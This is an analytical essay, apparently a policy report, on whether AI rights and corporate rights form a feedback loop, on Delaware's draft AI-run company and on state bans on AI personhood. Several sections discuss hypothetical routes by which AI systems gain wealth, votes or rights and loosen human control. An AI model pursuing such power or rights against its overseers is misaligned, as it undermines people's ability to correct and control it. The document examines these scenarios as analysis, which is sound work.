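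Delaware's rivals may not wait for the results. Texas and Nevada have recently drawn well-known companies away with laws that favour managers, and Fasken thinks another state or country could propose something similar to the AIC. The draft allows Delaware to make agreements with other states and foreign regulators to let AICs operate in their territory. These agreements would give an AIC a clearer right to do business elsewhere than the internal affairs doctrine can.

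## Whether AI rights and corporate rights feed each other

According to the feedback claim, arrangements like Delaware's AI-run company will lead to more such arrangements, in which AI systems win further protections and companies benefit from those protections. Supporters of the claim have called this process a slippery slope, a loophole, a shortcut and a ratchet. These terms describe different things, so evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

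### Slopes, loops and ratchets

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a situation where you might like decision A, but A makes it materially more likely that others will later adopt B, which you oppose. His main example is gun registration, which might lead to confiscation because the government would then know whose houses to search. Even if a careful lawyer could distinguish the two policies, the risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will.

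*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* puts more weight on reasons. Legal decisions usually need a justification, so a slippery slope in law is primarily a series of arguments, where accepting one makes the next harder to resist.

In a feedback loop, each change makes the next one more likely or larger. Volokh's example is a slippery slope but not a feedback loop, because gun registration might lead to confiscation, but confiscation would not lead to more registration. If corporate rights make AI rights more likely, that is also only a slippery slope, unless the AI rights then make further corporate rights more likely.

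A ratchet is a process in which steps one way are much easier than steps back. It doesn't need a loop. A city that can easily open parks but can never close one will end up with many parks, even if no park leads to another. A loop can also exist without a ratchet. Each person who wears a new kind of hat may encourage others to wear one, but everyone may have stopped wearing them a year later.

### Who has argued for which part

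The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out most of the argument in 2018. His paper *Human Indignity* starts from Bayern's method for putting an algorithm in charge of a company with no owners. Yampolskiy thought that once software had a company's rights, legislators might grant AI systems equal rights directly, for the sake of equal treatment. AI-run companies could also become extremely rich, finance politicians and help to put sympathetic people on the Supreme Court. Those people could then obtain special rights for AI systems "or at least expansion of corporate rights". AI systems that had gained power through corporate rights would then be helping to expand those rights, though Yampolskiy mentions this step only briefly.

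Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights or lack them. They think the best comparison for robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. They call the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen" that could help the companies behind AI escape legal accountability. On this account, the debate alone could do harm once it influenced courts and legislators, even if AI systems never won any rights.

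Ehrett adds that companies might gain even from rights that belonged to an AI system. A language model cannot exist without hardware, so the developer that owned the hardware would become the model's custodian and would speak for its interests in politics and in court.

The boldest version comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and from Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) conclude that "almost any rights" for AI systems, including those of a company without humans, would start a slide toward a "rights monster" that disempowers people. In a post announcing the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) predicts that some AI systems would use whatever rights they had to "ratchet" toward the full status of a natural person. Aguirre's podcast interview of the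 same day, 2 December, is titled *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* (Future of Life Institute). Both men warn of a loss of human control over AI, and company rights are more the starting point of their argument than its result.

Put together, these arguments need five premises:

1. Companies' rights do not depend on human traits.
2. AI systems can come under those rights.
3. Legal protection brings money, precedent or sympathy that helps to win more of it.
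4. Rights for AI systems enlarge the rights of the companies that own them.
5. The steps are hard to undo.

AI rights and corporate rights would reinforce each other only if rights for AI systems also benefited companies. Otherwise, one could lead to the other without being strengthened in return. The expansion would work as a ratchet only if legislatures could not easily take the rights back.

### Company rights without human traits

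In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company to test how much corporate rights depend on people. Reyes retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). Rupert Personless and his partners start a business that makes widgets. It grows, sells shares to the public and passes to professional managers when the founders retire. Later it buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would hardly change. Personless Corporation could still own its factories and enforce its contracts, and it would go on supporting political candidates who favoured its business.

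He was largely right about contracts and property. Company statutes give these rights to the company itself, and an unpaid supplier can enforce a contract without showing that anyone at the customer company is conscious. *Bellotti* gives some support for extending the point to speech, because the Supreme Court considered the value of the speech to voters rather than the nature of the speaker.

The best objection is that companies hold many of their constitutional rights on behalf of the people behind them. Reyes cites the law professors Margaret Blair and Elizabeth Pollman, who found that the Supreme Court generally viewed companies as associations of individuals and did not update that view as companies became more varied. The reasoning in *Hobby Lobby* makes little sense for Personless Corporation, which has no family whose faith a court could protect.

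Dan-Cohen's story also assumes the answer to the question it raises, since no court has had to rule on such a company. Under present law it could not even be a Delaware corporation, because Delaware requires human directors. The premise therefore holds for private-law rights, may hold for speech, and fails for rights that courts explain by pointing to believers or owners. Companies never had some other rights, such as the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court denied them in *Hale v. Henkel*.

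### AI systems using company rights

Hoel writes that an AI system running a company "inherits all those rights too". In 2018 LoPucki, whom *Human Indignity* quotes at length, gave a similar list of rights he thought an algorithm could use, including privacy, property, legal representation, equal protection and perhaps spending on political campaigns. He added, following Bayern, that the algorithm could then set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

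This is mostly accurate as a description of what an AI system could do. If a company may pay for advertisements that support a candidate, and an AI system decides how the company spends its money, the AI system can choose which candidate to support.

An AI system that manages a company can use the company's rights, but it does not inherit them. Similarly, a chief executive decides what her company says in public, but the company's right to free speech does not become hers, and she can no longer use it after the board dismisses her. An AI manager under Delaware's draft would be in a weaker position than she is, because its owner could also retrain it. In nearly every arrangement that exists or that legislators have drafted, a human or another company can end the AI system's use of the company's rights. The exception is Bayern's ownerless company, if the law permits it at all.

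### How one grant could lead to another

Volokh's article breaks the slippery slope into specific mechanisms that can be checked separately. One depends on people's dislike of unequal treatment. He imagines a state that is deciding whether to give parents vouchers for private schools. It could offer no vouchers, vouchers for secular schools only, or vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones. Any change needs 55 percent of the vote, because political systems favour the status quo.

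| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Secular only | All schools | 10% |
| None | All schools | Secular only | 20% |
| Secular only | None | All schools | 20% |
| Secular only | All schools | None | 10% |
| All schools | None | Secular only | 10% |
| All schools | Secular only | None | 30% |

A proposal to go straight from no vouchers to vouchers for all schools gets 50 percent and fails. A proposal for secular vouchers gets 60 percent and passes. Once secular vouchers exist, extending them to religious schools also gets 60 percent. The decisive votes come from the 20 percent who wanted no vouchers at all but think that excluding religious schools is worse than including them. Nobody has changed their mind. A later proposal to abolish vouchers gets only 50 percent, so the state keeps a policy it would have rejected at the start.

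The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a state let AI systems own money but didn't protect them from deletion. Some voters who had opposed any rights for AI might find it absurd that the law protected a system's bank account but let anyone with access to its servers delete the system. If enough of them did, this compromise would not last. But the slide can begin only if a majority first prefers limited rights to none, and public opinion is currently far from that.

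#### Judges and precedent

Volokh expects slopes of this kind to be more common in courts, because judges have to give principled reasons for the distinctions they draw. His historical example is free speech law, where American courts first gave strong protection to political advocacy. In 1948 the Supreme Court extended protection to entertainment, partly because it could not find a workable line between the two, and later courts extended it to most speech about sex. In a later blog post, *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, Volokh adds that judges are somewhat reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgment, so they may defer to an earlier court's policy views even when the earlier decision does not bind them.

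He also warns that a judge who allows A but writes "this decision should not lead to B" may have little effect on later judges who see no real difference between A and B. For example, Justice Powell's footnote in *Bellotti* about candidate elections did not stop the majority in *Citizens United*.

A legislature can also trigger a constitutional rule without meaning to. Under Supreme Court case law, a state can ban advertisements for an illegal product much more easily than advertisements for a legal one. Volokh points out that a state that legalised marijuana might therefore no longer be able to ban marijuana advertising, even if most legislators wanted to allow only the sales. For AI, the rule a legislature is most likely to trigger is the constitutional rule against taking property without compensation.

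Advocates of AI personhood rely on precedent, but they can cite a precedent that had no influence on the outcome. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against AI personhood, says legal theorists tend to cite either the standing of companies or Christopher Stone's 1972 argument for the legal rights of trees and rivers. Verso Books' *Two Problems with Personhood* goes further and treats the newer kinds of legal person as variations on the company. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) lists several proposals and grants from early 2026: a bill to recognise whales as legal persons in New Zealand, a declaration by indigenous tribes that the Colorado River is a legal person, and a measure giving legal personality to zygotes in Puerto Rico. Environmentalists and opponents of abortion had their own reasons for acting, and would presumably have acted even if *Citizens United* had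 gone the other way.

#### Small changes and changed attitudes

Other mechanisms work because most people pay little attention to the law. Voters may reasonably ignore each of a series of small changes that together add up to something they would have opposed. Delaware's draft could plausibly be one of these changes, because few people follow company law.

People may also infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that this effect depends on what the public perceives the law's justification to be. Someone who understood Delaware's draft as a way of supervising business software would infer nothing from it about what AI systems deserve, but someone who read only that Delaware wanted to give AI agents "their own legal identity", as one headline put it, might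 conclude that officials already regarded them as a kind of person. Inaccurate reporting could therefore make the public more receptive to later proposals for AI rights than the statute itself would.

#### Money and votes

Some decisions change who has political power. Volokh suggests that burdensome gun registration might, over time, discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to vote against confiscation. Giving AI systems the right to vote could shift power much more directly. An operator could create millions of new voters by copying files, and Hoel and Yampolskiy both point out that human votes would soon hardly matter. The AI voters could then grant themselves anything else they wanted.

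Money is a slower route. *Human Indignity* calculates that a million dollars, invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return, would grow to $1.6 trillion. A company could hold the investment that long because companies do not die. The calculation implies a return of about 10 percent a year before inflation, and it assumes no taxes, lawsuits or bad decades that force a sale. Yampolskiy also describes *Citizens United* as permitting unrestricted donations from companies to politicians, which it did not. His broader point still holds, because a rich company can buy a great deal of political advertising no matter who manages it.

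These examples show that "almost any rights" is too broad. A right to vote would help AI systems gain further rights, and a right to accumulate property might. A rule requiring developers to keep an archived copy of each retired model would give the model no money, no vote and no opportunity to campaign. The rule could serve as a precedent, but so could animal cruelty laws, which have existed for about two centuries without making any animal a legal person in most countries. Hoel would presumably reply that rights are by nature a loss of control, because freedom from control is "what rights are for". That is true of some rights, but an infant's right to an inheritance leaves her as much under her parents' control as before.

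### Public opinion and sympathy

Sympathy is the mechanism that most distinguishes AI systems from companies, because many people already talk to chatbots as friends but few have ever felt sorry for a company. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how this could develop. Attractive robots that listen patiently and keep secrets become people's friends, and by 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether they are a "slave race". More and more jurisdictions give them rights on a par with those of humans. Meanwhile, human politicians promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and in some countries AI systems later run for office. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it shows a route to AI rights that does not involve companies' constitutional rights.

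So far the American public is strongly opposed to legal rights for AI. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted in June, 77 percent of registered voters thought that AI should always be a tool under human control, 11 percent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 percent were unsure. Support was 11 percent among both Democrats and Republicans, and higher among voters under 30 (21 percent) and Black voters (24 percent).

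In a poll four months later by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. So the age group most open to AI rights is also fairly anxious about AI.

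With these numbers, the process in Volokh's model would stop at its first vote. Even if every undecided voter in the June poll came to favour some rights for AI, support would reach 23 percent, less than half of the 55 percent his example requires. But the pollsters asked about legal rights and personhood, not whether software should be allowed to manage a company. A voter could oppose legal rights for AI without noticing that her state had allowed software to manage companies.

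It is harder to say whether opinion is changing. TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* describes a study by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University, who surveyed nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and a different group of similar size in April 2023. The second group was more confident that machines could match human abilities and more firmly opposed to giving such machines equal rights. If that result is right, the arrival of ChatGPT made people less willing to grant rights to AI, which is the opposite of what the sympathy mechanism predicts.

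Some of the apparent shift, however, may come from a change in how Jones and Skiena recruited participants. Google closed its survey service between the two rounds, so they recruited the second group through Prolific, a website whose members take part in research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one in 2024 and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

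Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* reports that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally found only minorities in favour of any legal rights for robots, but that people show more moral concern when researchers describe an AI system as able to feel. Opposition may therefore depend partly on the belief that today's systems feel nothing, and that belief could change even if the law does not.

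*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked specialists to predict public opinion in a world with digital minds, meaning computers capable of experience. The median estimate was that 30 percent of citizens would favour giving them civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. Only 50 of the 67 participants answered, and their estimates varied widely. Participants expected support from people with close emotional attachments to digital minds, and resistance from people who feared losing power or resources. They also mentioned that developers might train their systems not to express a desire for rights.

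That last possibility weakens one of Hoel's main arguments. He expects AI systems to campaign for themselves, which no company or river can do without human help. But a developer decides much of what its model says about its own situation, and could try to train the model to campaign or to stay silent, depending on which suited the company.

### Who gains when an AI system gains rights

Ehrett's argument about custody shows how a right could belong to an AI system and still strengthen its developer. Suppose a statute gave a model a right not to be deleted and appointed its developer to enforce the right. If a regulator ordered the developer to withdraw the model because it was dangerous, the developer could challenge the order in court both for its own business and on behalf of a "helpless" client. Ehrett also expects the campaign for AI rights to have far more money than the campaign for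 chimpanzees did, because AI companies are rich.

The best objection is that a real AI-specific right would limit the owner. A right against deletion would require the developer to pay for storage. A right for AI systems to keep their earnings, which Salib and Goldstein propose, would divert money from the developer. A legislature could also make an AI system's guardian independent of its developer. In New Zealand, for example, no single party chooses the Whanganui River's guardians.

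Legal rights for rivers and forests have also made things harder for companies, which are legal persons themselves. The writer Cory Doctorow says on his blog Pluralistic that the most common opponent in lawsuits over the rights of nature is a limited liability company. Companies that lobby for AI rights would therefore have reason to be selective. They would probably support protecting AI output as speech, or rules that move liability from the developer to the system, and oppose a right to wages.

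Even the cases that favour companies often do not expand their legal rights. If an AI-run subsidiary takes the blame for an accident, its parent escapes a duty, which is what Birhane and colleagues fear, but gains no new right. If an AI system makes its owner rich, the owner gains power but has the same legal rights. A company's rights would grow if, for example, a court protected a chatbot's output and later used that ruling to strike down a rule about the company's own advertising. This could happen, but it would start from speech rights that companies already hold, and the court would not have to give the chatbot any rights.

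The weakest part of the claim that AI rights and corporate rights feed each other is the idea that AI rights would strengthen companies. Protections that a company controls can strengthen it, but they are hardly AI rights. Rights that an AI system could enforce against its owner would usually leave the owner worse off in some way.

### Taking rights back

Constitutional rulings such as *Citizens United* are hard to reverse, and a ruling in favour of AI systems would be too. Volokh's voucher example shows that even a statute can be hard to repeal.

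*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this problem would arise from courts holding that some AI systems are natural persons, rather than from company rights. The state creates companies and can dissolve them, so it could end any rights that an AI system has only through a company. If courts held that an AI system was a natural person, on this view, the law would be recognising a status that it did not create and could not simply withdraw.

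The distinction is sound, but dissolving a company does not shut down the AI system that manages it. LoPucki pointed out in 2018 that an algorithm could run a separate company in each of three jurisdictions. If a court dissolved one and seized another's assets, the third would be unaffected, and a replacement could cost as little as $70 and take an hour to form. A state also cannot dissolve companies for any reason it likes. A company closed for publishing political opinions would have a strong First Amendment case. Dissolving a company is therefore easy only in comparison with narrowing the constitutional rights that all companies share.

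Companies have generally gained rights over time, especially in speech, but there have been large reversals. Doctorow therefore exaggerates when he claims that corporate personhood "has monotonically expanded" since the late nineteenth century. Between 1897 and 1937 the Supreme Court often struck down economic regulation for interfering with freedom of contract, and employers used the doctrine against laws on wages and working hours. The Court abandoned the doctrine in 1937, when it upheld Washington State's minimum wage against a hotel's challenge. States had much earlier weakened *Dartmouth College* by reserving the power to alter corporate charters.

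Nearly everything now under discussion for AI would be granted by statute, and legislatures can make such grants reversible. Delaware's draft, for example, has an expiry date. The word "forever" in the title of Aguirre's interview would fit a constitutional ruling in favour of AI systems far better than it fits a trial like Delaware's.

### Why a loop need not run away

Even if each grant of rights leads to another, the total may level off. Suppose rights could be measured in units and each grant led to another half its size. A first grant of 1 would lead to grants of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total would never pass 2. If each grant is *r* times the size of the one before, and *r* is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *r*). The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

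| Size of each grant relative to the one before | Total after 10 grants | Total after 50 grants | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

The growth has a limit only if *r* is below 1. Here *r* is the product of two effects: how much company rights increase AI protection, and how much AI protection increases company rights. If each unit of new company rights leads to 1.25 units of AI protection, which is a strong effect, and each unit of AI protection leads to 0.4 units of new company rights, then *r* is 0.5 and a first gain of 1 for companies grows to a total of 2. If the second effect were 0.9 instead of 0.4, *r* would be 1.125 and the growth would have no limit. Doubts about whether companies gain from AI rights therefore matter, because a weak second effect can keep the total small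 even when the first effect is strong.

A feedback loop that levels off can still do lasting harm if its effects can't be reversed. If ten separate grants of rights are made over a century, each for its own reasons and each settling at 2, the total will be 20 if legislatures can't reverse them, but may be close to zero by the end if they can.

No one can measure *r* for legal rights, and it would not stay constant. It might be low for a right to make contracts and very high for a right to vote. It can also fall because nothing is left to grant. The spread of LLC statutes, for example, ended once every state had one.

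### Refusals and backlash

If *r* is high, there should be a series of successful extensions. Companies have won such a series in speech law, though they have been refused other rights, as in *Hale v. Henkel*. Attempts to extend rights to AI systems have almost all failed. Thaler lost in the American courts, and the European Union dropped electronic personhood.

Some of these refusals are stronger evidence than others against the claim that AI rights and corporate rights feed each other. New York courts rejected cases brought for chimpanzees and an elephant, which shows that judges resist claims based on what a nonhuman being deserves. An AI system acting through a company would not have to make such a claim, so these cases are weak evidence of how courts would treat it. Character Technologies' speech argument relied on existing doctrine, and the court rejected it only provisionally.

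There is also evidence that AI's greater prominence works against the loop by making grants of rights less likely. Yampolskiy wrote in 2018 that laws excluding AI systems from legal personhood were unlikely to pass, but by 2026, according to Hoel and Aguirre, at least four American states had prohibited legal personhood for AI. In Delaware, break-ins by AI agents made Senator Hansen hesitate over the trial of AI-run companies. Volokh allows for this effect, since a first decision can make a second less likely by alerting its opponents.

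Alarm of this sort can lead people to vote against a first step they think is good because they fear the second. Volokh, in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. If Salib and Goldstein are right that contract rights for AI systems would make a violent conflict less likely, legislators who refused those rights for fear of a rights monster could increase the danger they were trying to avoid. Volokh suggests pairing the first step with a concession to its opponents, so that neither side appears to have won.

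There is therefore much stronger evidence that corporate rights expand step by step than that AI rights and corporate rights expand each other. Judges have extended companies' speech rights beyond limits earlier judges announced, and those rights could come to cover AI output without any new law. But no AI system yet holds a right of its own, so nobody has observed whether such a right would expand the rights of companies. Rivers with legal personality have more often been companies' opponents in court.

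## Laws that deny legal personhood to AI

The most direct way to prevent AI systems from gaining legal rights is a personhood ban, a statute declaring that they are not legal persons. Idaho passed the first in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and its sponsor was worried mainly about rights for animals and nature. Some later bills cover only AI, and Ohio's would also specify who must pay when an AI system causes harm.

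### What states have passed and proposed

By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or passed measures to deny legal personhood to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

| State | Measure | Latest known step | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | In force since 1 July 2022 | No personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects; no liability rule |
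| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Became law in 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting state statutes; no outright ban |
| Utah | HB 249 | In force since 1 May 2024 | Public bodies may not grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals, land, water and other things; no liability rule |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Passed both houses in April 2026; reportedly signed | AI is not a "human being", "life" or a "natural person" |
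| Oklahoma | House bill | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 | Denies AI personhood |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Three committee hearings in 2025; no further step by August 2026 | No personhood, marriage, company office or property; owner or user responsible for harm |
| Missouri | HB 1746 and HB 1769 | Pending in June 2026 | Declares AI nonsentient; no personhood or marriage |
| South Carolina, Washington | Separate bills | Pending in June 2026 | Deny AI personhood |

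The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota's law as a ban on AI personhood, but Liebman, in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The original version would have denied personhood to corporations as well as to AI.

Tennessee's position is less clear. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 837 in April, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June. If the same site's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* describes the law's wording accurately, a court could not treat an AI system as a natural person but might still be able to treat one as a juristic person, like a company.

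Missouri and Washington had finished their regular sessions by June 2026, so any bill that had not passed would have to start again in 2027. Ohio's HB 469 will lapse unless both houses pass it before the state's two-year session ends on 31 December 2026. Some of these bills have a common origin. Ohio's bill shares whole phrases with Missouri's 2025 House bill, *HB 1462*, including a ban on treating AI as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

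### What Idaho and Utah ruled out

Idaho representative Tammy Nichols first proposed to deny personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". That wording could have included human beings, who are animals, and companies, which a court might have considered inanimate objects. Within a week she proposed a new version that protected companies and narrowed "animals" to nonhuman animals.

The final text, in the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), preserves the status of any business entity that Idaho recognised as a legal person before 1 July 2022. This presumably means kinds of entity, since otherwise the legal personhood of a company incorporated in 2023 would be in doubt. But it would not obviously protect a kind of company invented later, such as Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

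The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) binds courts, local governments, state agencies and the legislature. Utah's code defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another legal person, which again raises the question of whether personhood is one thing or a bundle of rights. Suppose a Utah agency let a registered AI system keep a deposit in its own name but gave it no other right. The agency has obeyed the law if legal personhood means the full set of rights that a company has, but has broken it if a single right is enough.

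The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had sued on behalf of Happy the elephant, took the stricter reading when it challenged the ban in January 2025. *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025) defines a legal person as anything with at least one legal right or duty. Utah lets people leave money in trust for their pets, and the group argued that the ban had abolished lawsuits to enforce those trusts. The state replied that someone with an actual pet trust could raise the problem. In May 2025 the court dismissed the case as unsuitable for a judge to decide, so the definition's meaning remains unsettled.

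### Why legislators wanted the bans

Nichols told an Idaho committee that nobody was campaigning for nonhuman personhood in the state and called her bill "proactive". Farming businesses had raised the issue with her because they feared legal rights for farm animals would interfere with their work. She also described a planned robot brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, were about to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman, who runs an animal-law programme and opposes the bans, calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal.

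Utah representative Walt Brooks got the idea for his bill from a constituent and at first laughed at it, but then decided that environmentalists were using personhood as a "weapon". One group that opposed the bill wanted the Great Salt Lake to become a legal person. AI was only a small part of the debate in either state.

Law professor Sital Kalantry later asked both sponsors about AI for an article in the California Law Review Online, *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry 2025). Nichols answered that natural rights came from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms", and that AI personhood would threaten individual accountability. Brooks expected AI to develop humanlike features but thought it still would not be a person.

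Kalantry argues that the two legislators in effect used human genetics as their test for personhood. By that test, an embryo is a person and an AI system is not, and both states have laws that treat embryos as human beings for some purposes. But both states also recognise companies, which have no genes, as legal persons. She thinks legislators who cannot give consistent reasons make the law look arbitrary and weaken public trust in it.

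Idaho senator Michelle Stennett had raised the same problem during the debate. Nichols replied only that her bill would not affect companies. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy denied that companies were legal persons in the relevant sense, although Utah's code includes them.

The sponsors made inconsistent remarks, but could have defended the bans better by distinguishing between inherent and instrumental reasons for personhood. This distinction would justify recognising companies and excluding AI for as long as AI personhood was neither deserved nor useful. Kalantry opposes AI personhood at present, relying on legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory, which weighs the interests of the entity and of society. Under this theory, AI systems could qualify for personhood if they became able to suffer, but a genetic test would still exclude them.

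### Ohio's bill, clause by clause

Ohio representative Thaddeus Claggett wants to stop people from blaming their AI systems in court. He told Evans, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that judges should hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". California has a narrower rule, which Kalantry notes forbids defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

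#### No personhood

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law, prevent Ohio law from treating them as conscious, and deny them every form of legal personhood. A legislature can decide who holds legal rights, but declaring machines nonsentient does not determine whether they feel anything. If researchers later found strong evidence that some system suffered, an Ohio judge might have to disregard that evidence, even in a case unrelated to personhood.

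#### No marriage

Under the bill, an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, and any attempt would be void. A husband or wife can often make medical and financial decisions for a partner who is too ill to make them, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, does not want software to acquire that role.

#### No company office

The Ohio bill would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company or partnership, or in any "similar role". Ohio would then have to amend the law before it could create its own version of Delaware's AIC. But the clause does not require human managers to use their own judgment, so a director could approve whatever an AI system recommended.

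#### No property

Under the bill, AI systems could not own or control property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", which may describe three different parties. If an accounting firm builds a bookkeeping service on another company's model, and a shop uses it to manage its cash, then the model's developer, the accounting firm and the shop all fit the description. Their contracts would normally make clear that the money belongs to the shop, but the bill does not specify who owns it if they do not.

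The word "controlling" is also awkward, because ordinary software already moves money between accounts. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* warns that the bill could interfere with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A court would probably read the clause as denying AI systems a legal right to control property. That reading would not affect such programs, but the drafters could easily have made it clear.

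#### Harm charged to the owner or user

The bill makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for any direct or indirect harm it causes. It does not expressly require proof that the person was careless. If a driver followed a navigation app through a field and damaged a crop, she would be liable as the app's user even if the route looked like a public road. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, but not merely because someone misused their product.

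Claggett said he did not want to blame companies when other people misuse well-made software. However, his bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system. A developer might therefore be liable as an owner for such misuse, even though another sentence of the bill excludes that liability.

The AI system could not be liable. Owners would have to supervise systems that could affect safety or property, and could not avoid liability by describing a system as "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners or developers would have to report accidents that caused death, serious injury or major damage.

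#### Limited liability

The bill would generally protect a parent company from having to pay for its subsidiary's breaches. A victim could reach the parent by showing one of the following:

- someone intentionally gave the subsidiary too little money in order to avoid paying damages;
- the corporate structure hid or deflected liability for harm caused by AI;
- the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself.

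In the earlier example, a heating company with $100,000 has an AI system whose faulty instruction causes a $5 million fire. Under the Ohio bill, no one could blame the AI system, and the heating company would be liable as its owner. But the shopkeeper would still be $4.9 million short unless she could prove one of these abuses or show that the parent company counted as an owner because it exercised authority over the system. Another sentence in the bill might help her, because it forbids companies to use exemptions in corporate law to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI. A court would have to reconcile that sentence with the protection for parent companies.

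### Objections to the Ohio bill

TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told legislators that the bill's definition of AI could include any rules-based software. It called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covers defective design. Cory Scott, who directs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, agreed that the definition was too broad, because it would include spellcheckers. But he said that product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If he is right, TechNet's argument about existing law is much weaker. He also wanted an exemption for open-source developers, who give their software away and could not afford the liability. Claggett promised to narrow the definition.

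Ehrett supports the bill's aims but thinks its wording works against them. If AI is a tool, he argues, legislators have no more reason to declare it nonsentient than to declare that a hammer is not a person. By forbidding people to treat AI systems as conscious or to marry them, the bill implies that there are grounds for doing so. It also describes AI systems as making recommendations and managing assets, which makes them sound like agents.

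His criticism is convincing about sentience. The bill could deny AI systems every legal right without mentioning their inner lives, and declaring that they have no inner lives invites debate on a question Claggett wants to close. The criticism is weaker when applied to AI systems holding company offices. Delaware's draft would make an AI agent a manager, which nobody has proposed for a hammer, so a state that objects needs to legislate about it.

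### An AI system sues in its own name

If volunteers sued in an AI model's name to stop a developer from deleting it, an Idaho judge could dismiss the case without considering whether deletion harms the model, because Idaho placed its ban on AI personhood among the rules on who may be a party to a lawsuit. Utah's ban would have the same effect. Either ban would probably matter in federal court too, because federal courts usually apply the law of the state where they sit to decide whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can sue.

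The bans in Idaho and Utah rule out claims under those states' laws, but the volunteers could bring the case in a state without a ban or argue that the model has rights under the US Constitution. No state statute can prevent a court from accepting the constitutional argument, though American courts have so far shown little sign of doing so.

### A company claims speech protection for AI output

Laws that deny legal personhood to AI do not prevent a company from claiming First Amendment protection for its chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so it did not need the chatbot to be a person. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but recognise companies as persons, and their residents have First Amendment rights regardless of AI's legal status.

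Ohio's bill would affect such a dispute only by making someone responsible for harm from an AI system's "output, or recommendation". If courts decided that the output was protected speech, this liability rule would have to satisfy the First Amendment like any other state law. The bans therefore leave open what Ehrett considers the easiest way for AI systems to gain legal protection.

### An AI-run company arrives from another state

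Suppose Delaware enacts its draft and a shop in Idaho refuses to pay for software it bought from an AIC. The AIC's owner sues in the company's name. The claim belongs to the company, not to the AI agent that manages it, and under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would normally decide who may manage the company.

The shop's lawyer could point out that Idaho's protection for companies covers only entities the state recognised before July 2022. The AIC's lawyer would answer that the AIC needs no such protection, because the ban applies to artificial intelligence and a company is not artificial intelligence. The AIC's reading is better, but a judge could reasonably disagree. Liebman cites a 2024 article in which Linda Halsey urges Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI. Utah's ban leaves much the same question open.

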